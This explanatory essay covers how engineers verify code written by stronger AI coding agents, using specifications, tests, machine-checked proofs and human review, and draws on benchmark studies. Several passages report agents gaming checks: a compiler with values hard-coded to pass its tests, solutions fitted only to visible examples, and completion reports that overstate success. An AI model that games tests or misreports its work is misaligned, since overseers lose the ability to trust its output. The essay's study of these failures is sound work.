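# How engineers can show that code written by a stronger AI agent is correct

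## What does it mean to show that code is correct?

A program is correct if it does what it is supposed to do on every input it will receive. Until recently, the people who checked a program could usually have written it themselves. That changed with coding agents, which are AI models that use tools to read, write, run and repair code on their own until they judge a task done. In *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, the programmer Willison (2025) called the growth of these agents the most important trend in language models that year.

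Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to let customers return part of an order. The agent finds the code that handles orders, edits four files, runs the shop's software to see whether the edits work, fixes what broke and reports that it has finished. The edits then go to a colleague as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody must approve before it becomes part of the shared codebase. The colleague does a code review, which means reading the change and asking questions about it, such as why the refund leaves out the delivery charge.

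A test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen case and compares the result with an expected one. For example, a test might simulate buying two mugs at £12 each and returning one, then check that the refund is £12. Willison adds that the test should fail if someone removes the code change, because a test that passes either way is no evidence that the change works. Testers call whatever determines the correct result the oracle. Here the oracle is a figure that a person typed in. For a new payroll system, it might be the old system's output for the same employees.

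A specification is a statement of what the program must do, separate from the program, such as "the refund for an item is the price the customer paid for it". It may be prose, examples, tests or logical formulas. A proof is an argument that the program meets its specification on all the inputs the specification covers, including the ones nobody tried. For example, a proof could show that no series of partial returns, however long, pays out more than the customer paid in. In a machine-checked proof, software checks every step of the argument. The essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* describes a machine-checked proof about real software. With little human guidance, Anthropic's model Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. It then proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original at every compression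 level, for inputs of up to about a gigabyte.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish between verification, which establishes that the code meets the specification, and validation, which establishes that the specification is what people want. IEEE (2016), an engineering standards body, covers both in its standard 1012, under which a product must conform to its requirements and also satisfy "its intended use and user needs". Verification can begin before the code is written. As LIMSWiki's *Software verification and validation* points out, reviewers can check a design against the requirements, and later the code against the design. Engineers often validate software through acceptance testing, which ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* defines as formal testing with respect to user needs and requirements.

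Code can easily meet its specification and still do something its owner doesn't want. Suppose a shop runs a three-for-two offer, and a customer buys three £12 mugs for £24 and returns one. The code spreads the discount evenly across the mugs and refunds £8, as specified. The customer now has two mugs for £16 instead of the usual £24, which the shop's owner never wanted. More testing against the specification won't find the fault, because the code does what the specification requires. Someone who knows the business has to look at the rule, or at the refunds being issued, and recognise that it is wrong.

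Only £8 is at stake with the mug, but *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* makes the same point about medical devices and voting systems, whose specifications encode values as well as logic. Writing such a specification formally doesn't settle who gets to decide what "correct" means, but it does let outsiders inspect the decision.

### When the reviewer could not have written the code

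Code review depends heavily on the reviewer's skill. A reviewer works out what each line does, guesses why it is there and compares it with what they would have written. A reviewer who could not have written the change has nothing to compare it with, and may not be able to tell from the code alone whether an odd-looking line is a mistake or the clever part.

The same essay describes a hypothetical case from cryptography. An AI rewrites a library that encrypts web traffic, and the new version passes every test. However, one branch depends on bits of the secret key, so the program takes slightly longer for some keys than for others, and an attacker who times it can learn something about the key. The essay describes the flaw as invisible to code review, which is probably too strong, because a specialist in timing attacks would know to look for it. Most reviewers lack that expertise, though,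 and would probably miss the flaw because the branch looks like an ordinary "if" statement.

Agents also write faster than people can read, which makes this worse. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) reports two colleagues' worries that readers skim, trust and move on, and that students become sure of results they cannot explain.

### Finding an answer and checking one

A weaker checker can still be useful, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, finding two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,051 can take many divisions, but checking that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication.

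The gap in difficulty between finding factors and checking them grows with the size of the number. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287 as factors of the 21-digit number 2<sup>67</sup> − 1. By a much-repeated account, the search took him three years of Sundays. A patient schoolchild can multiply the two numbers in an afternoon without knowing how Cole found them, and the check would be just as good if they had come from a machine or a known liar. Multiplying 83 by 97 shows that they are factors of 8,051, but showing that they are prime takes a further check.

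Miranda applies the idea to proofs. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is hundreds of pages long and few people can follow it, but the theorem itself is short. If someone writes both in Lean, a program can check the proof, and human readers only have to confirm that the Lean statement means the same thing as the theorem. Confirming this is still real work, and Miranda thinks a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. But it is much less work than checking the proof themselves.

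Most software can't be checked as simply as a factorisation, which is a single answer that anyone can confirm by multiplying two numbers. A program has to be right for every order a customer might place. Sorting is almost as easy to check as a factorisation, because anyone can confirm that a list is in order and that no items are missing, and a program can run that check on its own output each time. For other tasks, even a single output is hard to judge. It is easy to see whether a delivery route reaches every address, but not whether a shorter route exists.

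Code also has to meet requirements that nobody wrote down. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, collected 100 change requests from practising engineers, each for a codebase that the engineer knew. The median request was 148 words long, and the median reference solution changed 471 lines. Much of what separates a good change from a bad one has to come from the surrounding code and its unwritten conventions. For each change, the researchers had in mind the question "would you merge it?", which no single calculation can answer because it covers side effects on other features, the quality of the tests and the ease of later maintenance as well as correct output.

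Even experts who set out to build a check often get it wrong. Vrdoljak and colleagues recount OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, long the standard set of programming problems for comparing models. Although people had already screened the whole set by hand, 59.4% of the 138 problems that OpenAI audited had material faults in their tests or wording.

### What agents can and cannot do in late 2026

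It is fair to call an agent stronger than its reviewer in some respects, most plainly in speed. According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Anthropic used a team of agents to write a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, and the compiler can build a Linux kernel that boots. The essay also criticizes the compiler for containing fixed values put there to satisfy its tests. Agents can also work across a broader range of tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine models 69 long jobs in nine programming languages, ranging from a Ruby interpreter to cryptographic routines, and few engineers would be comfortable with all of them. Some of the jobs were also hard. In 18 of them, the agent had to speed up an existing library, and full marks required beating a reference solution's speed at every step without making the output worse. Claude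 Fable 5.1 earned full marks in 45.8% of its attempts at these jobs.

AI models have improved fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster gains in programming and mathematics. The reason it offered is that laboratories train models by rewarding success, which is easiest when software can recognise success automatically. Models have improved more slowly on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Agents have therefore had the least practice at getting work right when it is hard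 for a reviewer to check.

Results are uneven inside AI companies too. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. On the 100 requests that Vrdoljak and colleagues chose because they were difficult, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 67.3%, counting partial credit, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%.

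Agents have particular trouble noticing their own mistakes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) turned the histories of 140 open-source projects into 280 chains of 20 requests, where each request builds on the code the agent left after the previous one. Hidden tests graded every step, and the agent never learned the result. On average, the ten agents completed 95% of requests when given each one separately, but only 51% of the chains.

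Much of that drop comes from small failure rates compounding over many requests. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, chance of getting through 20 requests without a slip. In practice, 39% of the measured runs had no missed request and no broken test. The other successful runs went wrong but recovered by the end. Recovery was rare, and requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code.

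Cuadron and Gupta tested whether agent code is harder to build on than human code. They started the same requests from each, using code that had passed the hidden tests, and success was one percentage point lower on average with the agent code. So the damage came from mistakes that nobody caught. When the researchers asked models to judge whether a finished piece of code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Models also have trouble finding where a long job went wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), the best model located the first mistake in 26.8% of failed software-engineering runs.

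An agent's report that it has finished is therefore weak evidence that its code is correct. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, 65% of all steps failed, as did 57% of the steps that the agent reported as complete with no shortcoming mentioned. Reports from the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, were more reliable, but 26% of the steps it reported as complete still failed, compared with 43% of all its steps. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of their time limit, so lack of time was seldom the cause. Agents usually stopped because the tests they had were passing. In a web page layout task, Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the size of some elements wrong. The public tests included only 2 cases of that kind, while the hidden tests included 22. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes similar faults among agents that build other agents, including solutions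 that fit only the visible examples and code that looks complete but has little working functionality.

Agents also struggle with validation. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that places agents in a simulated company where 26 colleagues hold scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests that show whether a change works, but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments.

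### Where evidence can come from

Evidence from outside the agent helps even when it is crude. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed it one attempt at repair. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, although the repairs sometimes broke other things. A person who could never have written the code can often provide a message like that by running the program and seeing it fail.

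Engineers can get such evidence in five main ways. A person can read the change and judge whether it does what the requester meant. A second AI model can read it much faster, though it may make the same mistakes as the first. Tests run the code on chosen cases and compare the results with an oracle. A machine-checked proof covers every input in the specification, including those no tester thought of. Engineers can also release the change to a few customers and watch what happens. The owner of the mug shop would most likely have learned about the £8 refunds this way.

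## How can engineers state precisely what the code must do?

Each of these kinds of evidence comes from comparing the code with a statement of what it should do. Engineers can often write such a statement even when they can't follow the agent's code, and it can take several forms.

| Form | The refund rule in that form | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | "The refund for an item is the price the customer paid for it." | What the customer paid for one mug in a three-for-two offer |
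| Example | A customer buys two mugs at £12 each and returns one. The refund is £12. | Every other order |
| Contract | Before a refund, the customer must have bought the item and not yet returned it. Afterwards, total refunds must not exceed total payments. | The exact amount |
| Logical specification | A formula: for every order and every series of returns, the customer ends up paying what the items they kept would have cost on their own. | Whether the shop's owner agrees, and anything the formula omits, such as speed |

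### Prose, examples and contracts

Most software is specified only in natural language. Marc's Blog (2025) points out that almost all programs have begun that way, with customers and managers telling programmers what they wanted. Human programmers handle vague requests partly by asking questions, but an agent may pick one interpretation without asking. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4 if one copy of the 2 should stay, or 1, 3, 4 if both should go. Models typically keep one copy, and the code looks fine to anyone who didn't have the other interpretation in mind.

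Prose requests also tend to leave out the purpose. A developer writing for O'Reilly, a technology publisher, asked an agent for an app that would show when to leave home for the bus. The app predicted the wait perfectly, but for buses going in the opposite direction. The developer advises writing down who needs the behaviour and why, and what the software must never do. For example, if nobody writes that only administrators may delete other people's data, a reviewer may see nothing wrong with code that lets everyone do it. The same developer used an AI tool to collect requirements for Gson, a Google library that reads data files, from years of user complaints. One requirement was that Gson should reject ambiguous input. The tool then found that Gson silently accepted a repeated key if the first value was null, and the project accepted the fix.

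An example quickly removes an ambiguity. If a user asks for code that removes duplicates and adds that 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should become 1, 3, 4, it is clear that the code should drop every copy of a repeated number rather than keep one. But the example doesn't fully specify the code, because a program that returns 1, 3, 4 for every list also fits it.

A contract applies to every call to a piece of code. Its precondition must be true before the call, and its postcondition must be true after it. Software can check both while the program runs and stop a call that breaks either one. Marron (2026), in *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling*, develops a contract for a function that transfers money. The first version names only an amount and two accounts, so it allows negative payments and unlimited ones. The second requires an amount above zero and no more than $100. The third replaces the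 $100 with a limit that the user sets, and lists the account data that the function may touch. The last version allows a larger payment if a tamper-proof log shows that the user approved that amount for that payee. Marron notes that this version would still let the same payment go through twice.

A full logical specification describes the right result for every valid input, using phrases such as "for every" and "there exists" in a language that software can process. A program called a verifier can then try to prove, without running the code, that it meets the specification. In a few areas, engineers can generate the code from the specification instead of writing it separately. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system in which AI agents translate the prose standards for network messages into a specialised formal language. A compiler then produces the code that reads the messages. The system has done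 this for 20 standard formats.

### Sorting a list

Suppose an engineer asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that no number in the output may be larger than the one after it. A function that always returns 1, 2, 3 meets this specification. So does a function that always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

It is easy to leave a requirement out of a specification. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on giving AI models more precise specifications, includes a test meant to run a sorting function on thousands of random lists. The test checks only that the output is in order, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass.

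The missing requirement is that the output has the same elements as the input, the same number of times. For an input list L and an output list S, the specification becomes:

- for every position i except the last, S[i] ≤ S[i+1];
- for every value x, x occurs as many times in S as in L.

The sorted list must contain each number as many times as the original does, because otherwise 3, 1, 3 could become 1, 3. If the list must also be in order, each input has exactly one right answer, since there is only one way to put those numbers in order.

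Even this specification leaves a lot out. It doesn't limit running time, so a program could try arrangements of the list one by one until it reached one in order. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> arrangements, and checking them all at a billion per second would take 77 years. The specification also doesn't limit memory use. It allows the function to overwrite the original list while another part of the program still needs it, or to send a copy to a stranger's server. And if the function sorts customer orders by price, the specification doesn't determine which of two £12 orders comes first.

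Marron also discusses sorting, and argues that one example, such as 3, 1, 2 becoming 1, 2, 3, is enough to tell a model that the output should keep the input's elements. This is probably true if the model is trying to do what the user meant. One example gives much less protection against an agent that games the check, satisfying it without achieving its purpose, because the agent can handle that one case separately.

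### Compressing a file

A natural specification for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. But a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged also satisfy it. The theorem about zlib in the previous section has this form, so evidence that the Lean version follows the zlib format has to come from elsewhere, such as the library's existing tests.

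*How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020), a guide to writing properties that software can test on random inputs, gives a smaller example. Reversing a list twice should return the original list, but a "reverse" function that returns the list unchanged also passes that check. An ordinary test that 1, 2, 3 becomes 3, 2, 1 catches the error.

Requiring every compressed file to be smaller than the original wouldn't fix the compressor's specification, because no program could satisfy it. There are 2<sup>n</sup> different files of n bits and only 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would share a compressed version, and the decompressor couldn't return both. A workable specification might instead limit how much any file can grow and require a certain average saving on a fixed collection of typical files.

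### A slow program as the specification

Some behaviour is easier to express as a program than as a list of conditions. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* suggests that an inefficient but obviously correct program can serve as the specification for an efficient one. A person writes the simple version, perhaps with an AI model's help. An agent then writes the fast version and proves that the two always give the same result.

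Sorting is a good example of how a slow, simple program can specify what a fast one must do. The slow program finds the smallest number in the list, moves it to the output and repeats until the list is empty. Most people can see that this is right, but it takes about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million numbers. Fast methods take about 20 million, but it is much harder to see why they work. The engineer only has to understand the slow program. If proving that the two programs always give the same output takes too much work, the engineer can run both on many small lists and check the fast program's output against the slow program's.

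Hughes faces the same choice when testing a search tree, a data structure that keeps its entries in order. The simple check compares each entry with every entry below it. A faster check compares each entry only with its nearest neighbours, but seeing that this is enough takes some reasoning. Hughes uses the simple check because an error in that reasoning could hide bugs.

Hughes also warns against copying the code into its own test, since the test is then likely to repeat any misunderstanding in the code. The same could easily happen if one agent misreads the request and then writes both the slow program and the fast one. Comparing against a reference program can also be too strict. If two delivery routes tie for shortest, the slow program will return one of them, and a comparison that demands identical output would reject a fast program that returns the other.

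### How to check a specification

A specification can be too weak and accept wrong results, as the first sorting specification did, or too strong and reject right ones. Researchers call specifications that avoid these faults "sound" and "complete", but they disagree about which word goes with which fault. Lahiri calls a specification complete if it rejects wrong results, whereas Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, call that sound.

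A successful proof doesn't show that the specification is good. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that a specification can be enough to verify one program and still permit wrong ones. Lahiri argues that checking specifications is now the main bottleneck, because only the user knows what the user meant, and that researchers should look for ways to do it that take little of the user's time. Engineers can use four checks, most of them before any code exists.

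The engineer can start with inputs and outputs that they already know to be right or wrong. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a function that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, and returns −1 if the number isn't there. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1. They give four faulty specifications, and a different case exposes each one:

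- One requires every number to be larger than the last, so it rejects this list, which is a valid input.
- One checks only the list's length, so it accepts 3, 2, 3, which isn't sorted.
- One doesn't allow −1, so it rejects the right answer when someone searches for 24.
- One accepts any position that holds a 20, so it accepts position 3.

Wrong outputs are easy to produce in large numbers. Lahiri tests a specification by changing the outputs in correct input-output pairs and measuring how many of the changed pairs the specification rejects.

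The next check is whether a trivial program satisfies the specification, such as one that returns an empty result, returns the input unchanged, always gives the same answer or does nothing. The rule that refunds must never exceed payments fails this check, because a program that never issues refunds satisfies it. Experts miss such cases. Lahiri describes a specification, written by GPT-4, for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required everything in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an automated check then found that an empty result always satisfied it. Also requiring the result to include every element the lists share fixed the problem.

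Someone should also translate a formal specification back into prose and compare the result with the original request. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* proposes using AI models for this job. It makes sense to give the model only the specification, because a model that has also read the request may repeat the request instead of translating the specification. *FlowCheck* (2026), a tool for people who build web apps without programming, avoids much of the translation. Its specifications can describe only what a user sees and does in the app, so the tool's users can read them directly.

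Another version of this check is to have a model write the specification more than once and compare the results. A majority vote is risky because of correlated errors, which two checkers tend to make on the same cases. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, asked a model 30 times to specify a function that finds the last place in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, and returns −1 if there is no such place. Only five attempts were correct. Eight made the same mistake, allowing −1 even when there was such a place, so a vote would have chosen a specification with that mistake.

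One solution is to have the model write the specification in two artificial languages, designed so that it can't reuse the same structure in both, and to accept the result only if software proves that the two versions mean the same thing. On two sets of programming problems, the accepted specifications that allowed all the right answers rejected 98.6% and 96.2% of faulty programs, compared with 92.8% and 78.3% for the best rival method.

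Only the user can answer some questions, and the best ones to ask are about cases where two plausible readings of the request give different results. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that has a model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and uses those inputs to question the user. If the user wants the shared elements of two lists, the question might be whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, TiCoder drops the programs that keep repeats. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they correctly judged from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but people can answer such questions without reading any code. The mug shop's owner could have settled the refund rule by saying whether a customer who buys three mugs for £24 and returns one should get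 £8 or nothing.

Users will soon tire of answering questions if agents ask them everything. In *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, Pandey describes a Salesforce team whose agents at first sent almost every open question to an engineer. Most of the answers were already in the code or its documentation. The team then told the agents to look up what they could, give evidence for what they found, and ask people only for decisions. On one feature, which let users disconnect a setting from a data field, the agents asked only whether disconnecting should clear the whole value or keep the part that the user had typed. The team chose to clear it, which contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft specification, so the specification changed before the agents wrote any code.

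### How well agents write specifications

Agarwal and colleagues measured how well agents write specifications. Their benchmark, Verus-SpecBench, has 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The agent reads each problem in prose and, without having to solve it, writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for Rust code.

The researchers extended Verus so that they could run the specifications on actual cases. They then tested each specification on valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and wrong outputs. Many of the cases came from Codeforces "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's solutions. An average task had 234 cases, and a specification had to handle all of them correctly. The agents saw only three, none of which involved an invalid input or a wrong output.

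Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three models with downloadable weights scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications didn't compile. All of these models are older than the strongest ones in the previous section, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77% when the researchers counted only the cases that a specification should accept, but about a quarter of the specifications that passed this test were too weak to reject everything they should. The model also wrote correct code for 153 of the 187 problems that it had specified wrongly. When the researchers asked it to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that were wrong, which is a reason to run specifications on real cases as well as asking a model to read them. The tasks are self-contained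 contest problems with unusually careful descriptions, and the researchers expect specifications for whole codebases to expose further weaknesses.

Agents write worse specifications when they are shown faulty code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a prose requirement and a C program that might or might not meet it. For 903 wrong programs, each model's specification matched the requirement only about a quarter of the time. Across the three models, 185 specifications let a wrong program pass verification. In 111 of those, the model had apparently followed the program's faulty behaviour, and the other 74 were too weak.

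This suggests writing the specification before the code, or at least hiding the code from whoever writes the specification. A specification that mirrors the code is less likely to reveal a mistake, but it is easier to prove. When Wang and colleagues used correct programs, the verifier could prove 23% of the specifications that models wrote from the code alone, but only 9% of those they wrote from the requirement and the function's inputs and outputs. The researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning, so all of these figures could be higher in ordinary use.

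### A large change that nobody read

In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, Abenhaïm (2026) reports a much larger attempt to control code through its specification. The software was a coding agent with 717,725 lines of code in 3,648 files. Closing its window used to kill any running request. Abenhaïm wanted the request to continue and to reappear, with nothing missing or repeated, when the user reopened the window. Much of the code depended on the window staying open, and no test checked for the new behaviour.

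An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol turned the request into a specification. In 14 further sessions, it compared the specification with the existing code and corrected it about 85 times, and the number of files in the plan grew from 110 to 160. Abenhaïm skimmed the specification and froze it once the agent went a session without finding anything more to correct. The agent then wrote the code in under two and a half hours and spent up to an hour more on errors from the compiler and tests. In another 17 sessions, it compared the code with the frozen specification and made 116 corrections. It stopped after finding nothing to correct in two sessions in a row.

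Nobody read the code, and nobody ran the program until the end. The change touched 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430. Abenhaïm saw no bugs on the first run or in about thirty later sessions, and the existing tests still passed.

The result is impressive, but it is a single case. Abenhaïm's company makes the agent, the code is closed, and nobody tried the same task without the specification, so it is hard to say how much the method contributed. Thirty sessions may also be too few to reveal rare timing faults, a particular danger in this kind of change. The two clean sessions at the end are weaker evidence than they sound, because they came right after a session with ten corrections and the same model did all the checking. The protocol also depends on someone who knows the product well. The sessions checked the specification against the old code, and the new code against the specification,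 so only Abenhaïm could notice if the specification described the wrong behaviour.

### When the specification is as hard as the program

The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) that a specification precise enough to produce a working program has to turn into something like code. The main example is Symphony, an OpenAI project for managing coding agents. OpenAI published it with a specification that users could give to an agent to build their own version. The specification is a sixth as long as OpenAI's code and contains database fields, formulas and passages close to program code. Gonzalez gave it to Claude Code and asked for a version in Haskell. The result had several bugs, and after Claude fixed them, the program still made no progress on a request to create an empty repository.

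The essay *The Specification Spectrum* similarly objects that a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself.

Both objections are largely right about complete specifications, though how much they matter depends on the software. Sorting takes two lines to specify, but code that sorts quickly is considerably longer. An online shop has no such short specification, because much of its behaviour consists of separate decisions about discounts, taxes and deliveries, and somebody has to make each one.

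But Gonzalez's argument is about specifications that replace code, and a specification that only checks code can be much shorter. An agent building a program from an incomplete specification has to guess what belongs in the gaps, while an engineer checking a finished program against it leaves the gaps unchecked but can still use the rest. Panchekha, who formally specifies web page layout, says that most programs have many specifications at different levels, and that a single one covering everything is unusual.

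A partial specification can exclude whole classes of error. *Formally Verified Quite OK Image Format* (2022) mentions an earlier program for the same image format whose proof, as far as the researchers knew, covered only run-time errors. Such a proof can rule out faults like reading past the end of a list, a common source of crashes and security holes, even if no one has specified what the picture should look like.

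ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a more ambitious case, a Lean program that the blog's author wrote to decompress files in the Zstandard format. To decompress each block of data, the program builds a table and relies on it. The author specified four properties of this table, first in mathematical notation and then in words. They cover the table's size, the number of entries for each symbol, and which entries can lead to which others. Fast decompressors rely on these properties without checking them. Several language models could prove all four in about 20 minutes. The properties don't fix where each symbol goes in the table, so the program could build a table that has all four and still decode a file wrongly. To check where the symbols go, the author used the three sample tables in the format's published standard as ordinary tests.

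## What can people find by reading the code?

A person reading a code change can notice faults that no specification mentions, such as a line that copies customers' addresses into a log file. Most teams already rely on reading code to find faults, and researchers studied the practice for decades before coding agents existed.

### Code review before agents

In 1976 Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, published a method for inspecting programs in meetings. A small group with assigned roles went through the code to find errors, which the author then had to fix. Modern review is less formal. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a few reviewers commenting on a change without having to meet.

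Fagan wanted to find errors, but modern review is at least as useful for other things. Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft in 2013. Developers told them they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but fewer of their comments were about defects than they expected. Many comments suggested improvements to code that already worked, and reviews kept teams informed about each other's work.

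*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) likewise found that most of the problems fixed during review concern how easy the code will be to change later. An earlier study, cited by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, found that 77% of the problems were of this kind and 23% affected what the program did. Programmers have usually run their code before anyone reviews it, so fewer bugs are left to find, and the lower figure doesn't mean that reviewers overlook most bugs.

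### Experts reading code that had passed its tests

A study that METR published in March 2026 provides the clearest evidence that readers catch what tests miss. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also didn't have the projects' usual automated checks, so they relied mostly on reading the code.

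Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model whose changes they would merge on 34% of the tasks scored 34/68, or 50%.

On this scale, the models scored 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after allowing for their strictness with human work. The tests rarely rejected valid changes. Maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 of the tasks and found a valid one for only one task.

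Some of the rejections were about code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions, so not all of the gap comes from bugs. But the maintainers, who were experts on the code, also found functional faults that the tests had missed, rejecting changes that didn't solve the problem or that broke something else. Better test scores could hide such faults. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its changes passed without solving the problem.

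The study has several limitations. Its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human author can usually revise a change after comments. METR thinks better prompting or feedback could fix many of the problems. The human-written changes were short, averaging about 17 lines, compared with a median of 471 in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*.

### How many faults do readers miss?

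METR's study can't show how many faults the maintainers missed, because nobody knew how many there were. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, avoided this problem by planting the faults themselves. Their 35 participants included students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program by hand, produced another with a chat model, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then put four or five small faults into each program, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked the participants to find them.

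| | Code they wrote | Code they made with a model | Code they had never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of reported faults that were false alarms | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Someone who approves an agent's pull request is usually in the same position as the participants in the last column, who missed a third of the faults even though each program was a single short function and they knew it contained faults. A reviewer at work rarely has either advantage. The columns differ in how well the participants knew the code, so the results don't show that AI-written code is harder to check than human code. Participants said that remembering the original helped them spot 59% of the faults they found in their own code, and 34% of those they found in the code they made with a model.

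Less experienced readers do worse. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) reports that beginners correctly understood AI-written code in only 52 of 160 tasks, and that they failed more often when the code had bugs. In 55 tasks, they understood what the code was supposed to do but not what it did.

People could instead read something shorter than the code, such as the specification. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this with 86 Python programmers. The programmers saw a working function and judged whether an AI-written assertion described it correctly. An assertion is a condition that the program checks as it runs, and these were postconditions of a line or two. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were equally confident in both cases.

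Kaufman and Murali give an example of how such a mistake can look reasonable. A function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. The assertion compares only numbers with different values, which seems a sensible way to avoid comparing a number with itself. But this also skips pairs of equal numbers, such as the two 2s in the list 2, 2, 5. Their difference is 0, so if the limit is 1, the function correctly returns true, but the assertion rejects that result.

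The programmers' confidence matters as much as their accuracy. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which proposes replacing human inspection with agents, considers the objection that an unsure human reviewer will typically say so, while a model may silently approve. Human review has this advantage only if reviewers recognize when they are unsure, and these programmers often didn't.

### Why fluent code is hard to judge

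In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis argues that writing code forces people to understand it in a way that reviewing doesn't. Programmers who change an unfamiliar system by hand usually have to understand it first, or their changes won't work. But when an AI-written change already passes its tests, reviewers can approve it while wrongly believing they understand it. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they could explain everyday devices such as sewing machines, and Spinellis expects the same to be true of algorithms.

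Human mistakes also tend to be easier to recognise than a model's. A tired programmer forgets a case or misreads the request, and a colleague who thinks about the problem differently may notice. The mistake may also leave visible signs, such as a clumsy passage or a variable whose name no longer fits, whereas a model can write the part it got wrong as smoothly as the rest.

Spinellis reasons from general psychology, not from experiments on code review, but *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found a pattern consistent with that reasoning. Agents in the study were more likely than humans to write new code for something the project could already do, yet reviewers' comments on the agents' changes were more neutral or positive in tone. The code worked and looked tidy, and only someone who knew the rest of the project could see the duplication. Reviewers can criticize politely, though, so their tone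 is only indirect evidence of what they overlooked.

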